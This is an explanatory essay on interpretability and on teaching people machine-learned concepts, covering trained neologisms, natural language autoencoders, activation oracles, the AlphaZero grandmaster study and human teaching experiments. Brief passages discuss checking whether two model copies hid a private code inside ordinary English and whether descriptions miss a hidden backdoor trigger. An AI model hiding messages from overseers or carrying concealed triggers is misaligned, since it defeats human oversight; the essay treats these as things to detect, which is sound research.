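Park and colleagues found that Mistral sometimes described its new word for child-friendly answers with invented terms such as "poornessily". They suspect that these terms were failed attempts to produce the new word, which had appeared only in prompts. In the original method, the model can't output the word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a variant that also trains the entry the model uses to produce the word and adds more varied questions about the word's meaning.

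If machine-only synonyms are common, plug-in evaluation can confirm a definition that teaches people nothing, because the test requires only that the model respond to the text in the right way. A definition can identify content that the model uses even if readers can't follow the definition, at least until examples or a longer dialogue with the model explain it. To claim that people understand the concept, a researcher needs a second test, in which readers use the definition to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

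### Describing activations directly in text

Researchers define a trained word by examples of behaviour, but they can also ask a language model to describe something already inside the network. The standard method for autoencoder features is to collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and have a model write down what they share. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), OpenAI researchers first automated this in 2023, for neurons in GPT-2. To test a description, someone uses it alone to predict where the feature will be active in other text, then compares the predictions with the recorded values.

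The OpenAI researchers pointed out that a description of something merely correlated with the feature can also pass this test. For example, describing the "living room" feature as a response to living rooms in general would predict its activity well in English but not in French. A high score also doesn't show that the network learned anything, because Heap and colleagues found high scores in random networks too.

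*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that can answer questions about activations. It accepts activations, or the direction of an autoencoder feature, in place of some of the words in its prompt. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know, such as which words came next in the original text. They would have no such answers for an unnamed feature, so the oracle would have to generalise from familiar concepts.

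Good answers may not come from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared such tools with a model given only the input text. On some tasks the activations added nothing, so those tasks can't show whether a tool reads the network's internal state. When an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

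Natural language autoencoders check their descriptions in another way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for three of Anthropic's Claude models. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives one activation vector and writes a few short passages about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to recreate the vector. The verbalizer earns a reward when the reconstruction is close. The overall score is

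$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalising the verbalizer for drifting from their style.

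The two copies could still have developed a private code inside normal-looking English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. Researchers could apply the same test to the definitions of new words. If "lack" shortens answers but "shortage" and "absence" don't, the effect of "lack" doesn't come from the meaning it has for people.

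Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to plan interventions. As Claude Opus 4.6 finished the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead. Editing a description gives researchers a prediction of what the model should do, unlike ablating an unnamed feature.

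One weakness of this example is that the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common, and a random edit had a weaker effect. This is better evidence because the edited text didn't name the answer. But the model's behaviour here depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

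Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. The verbalizer invented quotations and named sources that weren't in the input, and this didn't become less common with training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. Researchers can check claims about the input against the original text, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking this way.

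Even an accurate description may leave out the concept. A score of 0.7 means that the reconstruction misses 30% of the variation in the activations, and a concept that is hard to express in English could easily be in the missing part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it.

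### How a successful definition can miss the concept

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, which is different from explaining it. They imagine a description with two parts: the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a false claim about the model's purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

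Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect this order if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right topic, whether or not it is true. They prefer interventions because a wrong claim about what a state does should lead to a wrong prediction. Even interventions don't always settle what a state means. In the odd-number experiment, the edited state could have been a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all three would have responded to the edit the same way.

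Plug-in evaluation is less exposed to this objection because it measures behaviour, but it has a similar problem. The highest figure in the table is 127%, for the definition of wrong answers. The training examples came from a model that had been told to give factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, but the definition calls for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, and doesn't mention factual errors. The judge rated how wrong answers were from 1 to 10. The training examples averaged 7.6, so closing 127% of the gap corresponds to about 9.3. A random string is an incorrect answer, but it differs from a plausible mistake. A stricter test would mix answers produced by the word with answers produced by its definition and ask a judge to tell them apart. If the judge could do so reliably, the definition would have missed something.

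The other main limitation is that people chose nearly all the concepts. Each of the seven in the table began as a short English instruction, so a good definition was always available. Definitions may be much worse for content that didn't start as a phrase. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to translate soft prompts (sets of embeddings optimised for a task) into English. The translations kept only 32% of the original prompts' performance on average, compared with 83% of the gap for the definitions of new words. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is in the expected direction.

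Two experiments came closer to machine concepts. In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word so that Gemma would favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" the new word. The difference shows that the word has some connection to Gemma's scoring, but not how Gemma's idea of quality differs from ours, because the ordinary word "good" might have produced a similar gap.

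In the second experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that Gemini considers more probable than a reference answer. They trained it together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. Requests that used the "likely" word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when Gemma saw five examples instead. This is impressive for a concept that people have no feel for, but much of the success may come from the answers being short. Requests that used the "short" word produced likely answers 72% of the time, slightly more often than requests that used the "likely" word.

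Hewitt and colleagues reply that the "likely" word doesn't just shorten answers, because only 4% of the answers were short when they asked for answers that were both likely and numerical. But only 24% of the answers in that test were likely, compared with 10% when they asked for numbers alone. The word seems to have captured something besides length, though much less than one would infer from the 67%. No ordinary word fits this concept, but it already has a specification, because a program can calculate the probability of any answer.

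A researcher could train a word for an unnamed feature in much the same way, by sampling several answers to each question and preferring those that activate the feature most. If a paraphrase of the model's definition of that word still raised the feature's activation on new questions, the definition would probably describe at least part of what the feature responds to. The result would be weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the feature. Training can adjust thousands of numbers in the new embedding (4,096 in Mistral's case) until the right behaviour appears, so a word that works may have created a new way to control the model.

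## The AlphaZero study: teaching a network and four grandmasters

People can teach a concept without naming or defining it, by showing a learner examples and then testing the learner on new ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They published a revised version in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

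The researchers were looking for machine-only knowledge, meaning things that AlphaZero has learned and people haven't. But people already know much of what AlphaZero has learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game. A search for new concepts will therefore also find many that players already know.

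Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant to that task. Teachability is how much a learner improves on unseen cases after seeing examples of the concept. Their definition almost requires teachability, because a pattern that no learner could pick up and apply wouldn't count as knowledge.

### Finding the vector behind a plan

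AlphaZero chooses its moves using a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and Monte Carlo tree search, which uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain a plan rather than a single position, so they compared the line of play that AlphaZero rated best with a lower-rated line from the same search.

They recorded one layer's activations at every step of both lines, then looked for a direction along which the preferred line never scores lower:

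$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+\ge v^\top z_t^-\ \text{ for all }t\le T$$

Here $v$ is the concept vector, $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and inferior lines, and $T$ is the number of moves. $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. As printed, a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so a working version needs another condition, such as a minimum difference between the two lines.

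Suppose a layer has three neurons and the minimum difference is 1. After one move, the preferred line's activations exceed the inferior line's by (2, 1, 0), and after two moves by (−1, 1, 2). Only the second neuron is higher both times, and the smallest vector that works is (0, 1, 0).

Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They also propose ignoring pairs of lines with similar ratings, since AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

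A pair of lines gives one constraint per move, but each layer that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 neurons, so many vectors satisfy the constraints. The method selects one for its sparsity, which may not be the one AlphaZero uses. The researchers narrowed the choice by adding inferior lines that branch off from the preferred one a move or more later. They still expected many of the resulting vectors to represent known concepts or to fit only a single position.

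To favour advanced concepts, the researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games on which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so the stronger one should score about 61% of the points in a match. If a concept explains such a disagreement, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training.

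Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with activations on positions from grandmaster games. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from the human games spanned 7,857. In layer 23, they spanned 6,771 and 6,544. Greater variety in AlphaZero's positions could have produced these differences, but Schut and colleagues point out that the raw board positions from its games spanned slightly fewer directions than the human ones, 728 against 730. This is a crude measure of variety, because an unfamiliar arrangement of pieces adds no new direction to the input if each piece has appeared on its square before.

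*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent reason to look in late layers. It studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy falls to 50–65%. This decline doesn't show that machine-only concepts have replaced the human ones, because a network may drop a human concept once it has used it.

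Schut and colleagues also tested their method on concepts that people had already labelled, and report that it finds good vectors from little data. Their preprint includes an amplification test on known chess themes. If a vector represents a theme, steering with it should make the network more likely to choose moves that serve that theme. Like other tests with known answers, this one is stronger evidence for the method than for any new concept. The main text of the journal article doesn't report amplifying or ablating any of the new vectors.

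### Teaching an earlier version of AlphaZero

To find examples for teaching a concept, the researchers searched, for each vector, for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. They called these positions prototypes. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would continue with a rook capture on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 so that the pieces can regroup on the other side. This plan relieves the pressure on the black king and takes many moves, but Schut and colleagues say it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They loosely describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

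The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. It had to understand chess but not the concept. The researchers therefore used the latest version that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They split each concept's prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, then trained the student to imitate the teacher's move probabilities:

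$$\text{loss}=\sum_{x\in X_{\text{train}}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\,\pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi(x)$ is the set of probabilities that a network assigns to the possible moves in position $x$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. After training, the researchers counted how often the student and teacher preferred the same move on the test set.

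A student might improve after any lesson from a much stronger player, whatever the topic. As a control, other students learned from positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games. The students who learned from a concept's prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes of that concept. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach.

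Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did, which complicates the idea that they learned a specific concept. Prototypes seem to teach some good chess in general, perhaps because they are more instructive than the average position. The preprint's appendix includes a control with random concepts, and the journal article asserts that a random vector would lead to no improvement. This makes it less likely that the selection procedure alone produces good lessons. A vector could still pass the teaching test by picking out instructive positions that have little in common.

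This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Some may have failed for reasons unrelated to teaching, because Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the requirement that the student start below 20% agreement.

Success with a student network also doesn't guarantee success with people. The student is an earlier version of its teacher, so it may already have most of the concept's components. The test also measures only moves, so it can't show that the student learned to represent the concept in a way similar to the teacher's.

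### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

A teachable concept may still be one that every strong player has, so the researchers added a filter for novelty. They calculated a set of basis vectors from the activations on AlphaZero's games and another from the activations on human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from $k$ vectors of each set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

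$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

The $u_i$ are the basis vectors, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the weights that rebuild $v$ most closely. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), a human basis vector of (1, 0) leaves an error of 0.64 and an AlphaZero basis vector of (0, 1) leaves 0.36, giving a score of 0.28. Schut and colleagues accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

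The novelty filter is fairly lenient. A concept passes even if the human games explain it almost as well as AlphaZero's games do. Since every candidate came from AlphaZero's games, those games would probably explain even a familiar concept slightly better.

The filter detects content that is less common in human games, but people may already know that content. Grandmasters may know an idea well and avoid it because they can't calculate its consequences during a game. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones such as sacrificing material, but they argue that it can still be new if it applies to particular arrangements of pieces that call for unusual considerations.

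### Thirteen concepts and four grandmasters

The final test was on people. Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, and gave each of them a different set of three or four concepts. The study had three phases:

1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles for each concept. Each puzzle was a prototype position, and the task was to find the best continuation.
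2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines AlphaZero preferred.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They gave the grandmasters no label for the concept behind a puzzle and asked for a written summary of each player's thinking. Under the preprint's scoring rule, a right move found for the wrong reason was incorrect. This makes a lucky guess less likely to count as correct, but it leaves more to the scorer's judgement.

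| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 47% |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25% to 47% |

The preprint gave only percentages, so the counts here come from the journal version. The two versions agree except on the last grandmaster's final score, which the journal's table lists as 7 of 15. The preprint's 44% fits 7 of 16 instead, as does the 6-percentage-point gain that the journal article reports for this player.

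One concept that a grandmaster apparently learned involves quiet moves that improve the position of the pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's defences enough to allow a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total, and still have the better position.

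In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move to d2. In one continuation, it later gives away a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that what the two puzzles have in common may not be immediately clear. To help interpret the concept, they compared its vector with the vectors of human-labelled concepts and found positive links to gaining space for White and to recapturing material.

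This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. If the player's ability had not changed, and any two of the eight puzzles were equally likely to be the ones solved, both would come after the lesson 21% of the time. The case illustrates what a machine concept might look like, but it isn't good evidence that the player learned this one.

The grandmasters' scores failed to improve on five of the 13 concepts, staying the same on three and falling on two. This doesn't show that those concepts are harder for people to learn, because chance could produce a similar result even if every lesson worked equally well. Suppose each lesson doubled a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%. With four puzzles before and four after, scores would still fail to improve on about 34% of concepts, or four or five of the 13. The scores are therefore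 informative only about the average improvement, not about which concepts the grandmasters learned.

### How much the scores can support

If each puzzle counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the overall improvement runs from about 4 to 40 percentage points. Some improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain. Nearly half of the 11 additional correct answers came from the first grandmaster. Without that player, the score rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and the interval runs from about −5 to 38 points. Removing the player who gained the most biases the estimate downward, but it shows how much the result depends on one person.

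Schut and colleagues analyse the results by concept instead. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. This standard error is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the changes were as similar in size as these figures allow, the standard error would be about 0.32, which would put the average 2.7 standard errors above zero rather than seven. The gain would still pass the usual test of significance, but a wider spread of changes could make it fail.

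A cruder calculation ignores the size of each change and counts only its direction. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about one time in 18. All of these calculations also treat puzzles or concepts as independent, even though several share a player. If one grandmaster was tired in the first phase, every concept that player worked on would seem easier to learn. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one would be needed to draw statistical conclusions.

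### Other reasons for the scores to rise

Even if it were certain that the grandmasters improved, they may have done so by getting used to the task rather than by learning the concepts. The student networks had a comparison group that learned from other positions, but neither version of the study describes a comparison group of grandmasters.

The grandmasters may also have worked out what kind of move to look for. The researchers had collected positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and the solutions often went against normal principles. After seeing a dozen or more, a player might start to distrust the natural move in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players are less susceptible because they already search for non-obvious ideas. This reply isn't very convincing, since the grandmasters solved only a quarter of the puzzles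 at first and sometimes chose the natural move that AlphaZero rejects.

Researchers could test this explanation by adding to the third phase puzzles from a concept the player had not seen. If scores on those puzzles rose as much, the player would have learned a general lesson about surprising moves. Researchers can make such comparisons much more precisely in controlled teaching experiments with larger groups.

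Variation in puzzle difficulty is a smaller problem. Puzzles were assigned to phases at random, so neither phase should be easier on average, and the confidence interval allows for some chance differences. But four puzzles per concept are too few to even out differences in difficulty within a single concept.

The study counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so its moves are usually good. However, a grandmaster who found an equally good alternative would get no credit, and one who learned to imitate AlphaZero's style could score higher without playing better. A separate chess engine could have rated both the grandmasters' moves and AlphaZero's to show whether the grandmasters' choices improved.

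In the Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger discusses the preprint and questions whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts. The blogger argues that strong players often recognise an idea but reject it because they miss a critical move in the variations. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, and whether it works here depends on a long variation in which a pawn on h6 instead of h7 decides who is better. AlphaZero can calculate such variations far more reliably than a person.

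This objection explains the low scores in the first phase better than the higher ones in the third, because studying a dozen solutions doesn't make anyone much better at calculation. The solutions could, however, show a player which unlikely moves are worth calculating. That would be real learning, though it might not involve a new concept. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas are relevant in which positions, while AlphaZero is more flexible about when to apply them. If so, some of the machine-only knowledge may involve concepts that people already have but didn't know were relevant, like the weekday in the loan example.

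### Which of the four claims the study supports

The study best supports the claim that the concepts have content, because student networks handled new cases of a concept much better after learning from its prototypes than after learning from random positions. The evidence from the grandmasters is only suggestive, because they could have improved by learning something more general. Neither result required anyone to put the concept into words, so teaching is unusually well suited to concepts without names.

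The evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts is indirect. Each vector separates lines that AlphaZero prefers from lines it rates lower, but this is only a correlation. A direct test would be to ablate one of the new vectors and check whether AlphaZero still finds the moves in that vector's prototypes, especially with random directions ablated as a control.

Schut and colleagues don't report a stability test in the main text. They could have repeated the search from different positions, or in a second AlphaZero trained from scratch, and checked whether similar vectors appeared. The unseen prototypes don't test stability, because the researchers used the original vector to find them.

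In chess, a concept refers to something in the world if the plan it describes improves the chances of winning. AlphaZero's strength is good evidence that its plans generally do, but the study used AlphaZero both as the source of the concepts and as the standard for grading the grandmasters' answers. For an independent measure, researchers could have strong engines play many games from each prototype position, some starting with AlphaZero's move and others with the natural alternative, and compare the results.

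## Other experiments that teach people what a machine has learned

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging learning programs partly by how much people could learn from them. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarises his three criteria. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also outputs its hypotheses in symbols, such as written rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach a hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

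The AlphaZero study had no comparison group of grandmasters. Other teaching experiments have used larger groups and better controls, but mostly to teach ideas that are easier to put into words.

### Rules with invented predicates

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, define the effect of a machine's explanation as

$$\text{effect}=\bar{s}_{\text{taught}}-\bar{s}_{\text{self-study}}$$

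Each $\bar{s}$ is a group's mean score on new cases, which people attempt without looking back at the study material. The taught group studies an explanation that the machine produced from a set of examples, and the self-study group studies the examples alone. Researchers draw both groups at random from the same population. If the taught group averages 80% and the self-study group 65%, the effect is 15 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation lowered scores.

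Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran the early experiments with inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples and background facts. Such a program can invent predicates, which are properties or relations that it defines for itself. For example, a program whose facts mention only mothers and fathers might have to learn the relation "grandparent". Without a new predicate, it needs four rules: mother's mother, mother's father, father's mother and father's father. It needs only three if it invents a relation called p1, which holds if one person is another's mother or father, and defines a grandparent as p1 applied twice. For great-grandparents, it would need eight rules without p1 but still three with it.

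The program supplies a rule that gives p1's value for any two people, which is the part that a swap test needs. It doesn't supply the name "parent", which is what people would call p1. In experiments published in 2018, Muggleton and colleagues found that how well people understood a program depended on its complexity and on whether it contained predicates without meaningful names. In another experiment, people couldn't learn a relation from examples alone but could apply the program's definition of it correctly. Ai and colleagues describe this work as the first empirical demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

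The result shows that people can learn something from a machine that they would not have found in the same examples. It is less encouraging for features in neural networks, because a logic program's concepts are already written as short rules, while producing such a rule is the hard part with an unnamed feature.

Even a correct rule can be a poor way to teach people. Michie thought that people can use a program only if it balances how much they have to remember against how much they have to compute. A table of every answer requires too much memory, while a very compact rule may require too many steps. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested a related idea, the cognitive window, by teaching people a simple two-player game. People who received a machine-learned theory within the window did significantly better than people who taught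 themselves, and those who received a theory outside it did significantly worse.

The order of lessons may matter too. A program needs fewer examples to learn a new concept if it can reuse predicates it has already learned, and *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) conjectures that a good sequence of lessons helps people for the same reason. In that study, explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method for sorting lists. If an unnamed concept depends on other unnamed concepts, people might therefore be able to learn it only after lessons on the others.

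### A sound strategy that explanations failed to teach

People wrote the templates for the explanations in these experiments, which takes expert effort for every new subject. Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could do the job instead. In their main task, an electrical circuit has exactly one faulty gate, and a participant chooses where to test first. The best test divides the possible faults as evenly as possible. If $p$ is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the expected information from a test is

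$$H_b(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives only 0.54. Ai and colleagues scored each choice this way, then rescaled the scores so that the best available test always got 1.

A logic-programming system learned the halving strategy from example circuits. Language models translated its programs into English explanations, and three models rated the explanations, including two that had helped write them. The researchers checked the highest-rated quarter for errors and picked which ones to use. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 taught themselves, 62 received these explanations, and 42 received short ones written by experts. Everyone got feedback during practice. The final test had 15 problems that the same strategy could solve, five each on circuits, blocked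 water pipes and searching an ordered list.

The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any kind of problem. The language-model judges had rated the machine-written explanations higher than the hand-written templates from earlier experiments, even though those templates had helped people learn. So good ratings from a model can't replace testing with real learners.

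Ai and colleagues also looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on the first test problem. On circuits, those with the short expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than either of the other groups. The highlights they saw on the practice diagrams can't alone account for the difference, because the group with machine-written explanations saw highlights too and did no better than the self-study group. The finding is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis with fewer than 20 people per group on average. For water pipes and lists, an advantage appeared only after the researchers divided the participants further by reading time.

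Halving the possibilities provably yields the most information from a single test, so researchers who used teachability to identify real concepts would have wrongly rejected this one because of the failure. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. With groups of 40 and 62, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

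### Passing a discovery from one generation to the next

People may learn something from a machine and then be unable to teach it to others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied this with 1,155 people and a game in which a player makes ten moves through a network of locations. Each link between locations adds or subtracts points, and players see only the links that leave their current location. Always taking the largest immediate reward earns at most 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200. The best strategy is to accept three early losses of 50 to reach links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50).

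The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, the first generation had five people and three machines, which had learned the game by trial and error. The other 15 had only people. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether that player was a machine. They watched and copied this player's moves on four networks, and tried to solve each one on their own. They then recorded their own solutions to four new networks for the next generation.

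None of the 195 people in the first generations found the best strategy. In the all-human populations, only one of the 600 participants found it, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, at least one person in the generation after the machines used the strategy. In nine of those populations, people were still using it at the end.

| People compared | Average advantage of populations that began with machines | 95% interval |
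|---|---|---|
| Second to fifth generations | 309 points | 197–421 |
| Second generation only | 405 points | 293–514 |
| Fifth generation only | 229 points | 72–407 |

Participants learned the strategy only from demonstrations. They wrote down their approach to the game, but the next generation never saw these notes. In the populations that began with machines, 30% to 50% of people in each later generation wrote about deliberately accepting losses, while almost nobody did in the all-human populations. A concept can therefore spread by example, and some learners will describe it without help.

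This success depended on a well-chosen game. In pilot experiments, people discovered simple strategies without help from machines, and they couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The final strategy was very hard to find but takes only a sentence to state. Many machine concepts may be hard both to find and to state, and the experiment provides little evidence about those.

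### Teaching doctors a difference they had not seen

Neural networks can tell whether a photograph of a retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, comes from a man or a woman. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUROC of 0.93 for a network trained on 84,743 photographs, and notes that clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas. People had no name for the visual features that predict this familiar outcome.

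In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network on 4,746 images of healthy eyes, studied visualisations of its decisions, and wrote down 14 measurable differences between male and female eyes that the visualisations suggested. Nine of the 14 were statistically significant in 100 new images, and five of those nine were still significant in another 400 images after correction for multiple tests. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more nodes and branches, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker.

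Chance is unlikely to explain the five differences that passed both rounds of testing. If none of the 14 differences were real, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing each round, we would expect 14 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.035 of them to pass both. But four of the five describe blood vessels, and longer vessels probably tend to have more branches and cover more area, so there may be closer to two discoveries than five. The images in both rounds also came from the same hospital, so a quirk in how it takes photographs could have affected both.

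Delavari and colleagues then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Beforehand, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex, and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. After a brief training session, their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations. This is a very large effect, but it gives little indication of how accurate they became. If the standard deviation were about 5 percentage points, for example, the gain would be about 13 points.

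The study is good evidence that the features track something outside the network and that people can learn them, but weaker evidence that the network uses them. Delavari and colleagues treated the visualisations as a source of ideas rather than an exact account of how the network decides. In the earlier study of a different network, accuracy on a separate set of images was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision. None of the five confirmed features describes the fovea, so networks may rely on other differences that nobody has yet taught doctors. Diseased eyes may also show further differences, as *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests for people with diabetic damage to the retina.

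### Predicting when an unnamed unit will respond

The retinal study needed a written list of features. In a simpler test, people predict a network's internal activity directly, so nobody has to describe the concept. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people photographs that strongly or weakly activate one unit of an image network. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more, and the researchers checked their answers against the network's activations.

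People chose correctly 92% of the time. With synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit, they were right 82% of the time. With no reference images, they did little better than guessing, so people couldn't find the answer just by picking, say, the more striking of the two photographs. Experts on image networks did no better than other participants.

These scores overstate how well people understood the units, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Accuracy with natural reference images was about 80%. For two of the networks, they made the test slightly harder by choosing photographs around the 99th percentile of activation instead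 of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were easy to predict in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

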